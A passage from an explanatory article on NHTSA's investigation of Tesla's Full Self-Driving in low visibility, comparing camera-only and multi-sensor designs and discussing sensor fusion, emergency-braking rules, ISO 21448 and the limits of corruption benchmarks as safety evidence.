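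Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding since. The investigation was apparently still open on 5 December, when the AI-generated Chinese car column 试驾备忘录 (2026) discussed it as a current case in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*. If NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla does not issue a recall, a panel would consider whether to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*. Outsiders may still learn little about the causes of individual crashes because the public versions of federal crash reports are redacted, as Hill and Parkinson (2026) also note in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

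### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that cameras and good enough software should be sufficient because people drive with their eyes. He also argues that radar or lidar adds risk when it disagrees with the cameras, because it is then unclear which sensor the system should rely on. According to 试驾备忘录, Tesla developed its own high-precision radar and put it in some cars, but dropped it because the company thought it made the combined signal noisier.

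Tesla says that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance from glare. Working from the sensor's raw readings could plausibly preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it could not recover light that fog scattered before it reached the lens. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its test results and everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

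Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, argues that different sensors compensate for one another's weaknesses. Cameras can read signs and traffic lights, lidar measures distance directly by day and night, and radar measures distance and speed and works well in rain, fog and snow. The sixth-generation system that Waymo introduced in 2024 has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views so that one sensor can back up another.

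The standard answer to Musk's question about which sensor to believe is to weight each measurement by 1/σ², where σ is its estimated error. Suppose a camera system estimates that a car is 50 m away, give or take 10 m, and radar measures 40 m, give or take 1 m. The combined estimate is 40.1 m. But if fog makes the camera system overconfident, and it reports an error of only 2 m, the combined estimate is 42 m. Extra sensors therefore help most when each one's uncertainty is well calibrated, and corruption tends to make calibration worse.

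The objection that sensors can conflict is strongest against crude radar, which can mistake a bridge or a sign for an obstacle and make a car brake for no reason. It is weaker as a general argument, because disagreement between two sensors is a warning that one of them is wrong. A second camera is less useful for this, since the same fog affects both cameras. Lidar can also miss objects in heavy rain and fog, as the test vehicle's lidar did in *MetricAnything*, so adding it does not remove the need to detect failures. Comparing the two companies' crash records would not settle the dispute, because their cars also differ in maps, operating areas and whether a human supervises.

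### Braking rules and ISO 21448

US rules on automatic emergency braking test the car's performance, regardless of which sensors it uses. A rule issued in 2024 requires new cars to brake for vehicles ahead at up to 90 mph and for pedestrians at up to 45 mph. Its tests include darkness but exclude rain and fog. In late November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 because the technology had "not progressed as much as expected", Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. The group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary.

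ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, goes further into foreseeable bad conditions. It covers hazards that arise even though every component works as designed. In its terms, fog can be a "triggering condition" that turns a limitation of the perception system into dangerous behaviour. The standard asks manufacturers to:

- identify such conditions and limitations, as well as foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road;
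- assess the risk and reduce it, for example with better sensors, limits on when the system may operate, or earlier warnings;
- test the hazardous situations they know about, and gather evidence that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low;
- continue to look for new hazards once the cars are on the road.

ISO 21448 sets no minimum Abs Rel or δ1, so manufacturers have to justify their own criteria. Corruption suites could supply part of the evidence. They help find weaknesses early and check that a software update has not made a model worse on blurred or noisy images. But KITTI-C would make a poor acceptance test because its scores don't show how often a car misses an obstacle or how early it warns the driver.

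A more useful test would measure the distance at which a system reliably detects obstacles in fog of a known visibility. If that distance were 40 m, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds could stop before hitting a stationary obstacle only at speeds up to about 73 km/h. The manufacturer could then limit the speed in such fog, with a margin for error, or hand control back to the driver in good time.

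Limited data is another problem. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than one obstacle in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. KITTI-C has only 697 distinct views, and many of the 500 images in DrivingStereo's fog test may show the same cars.
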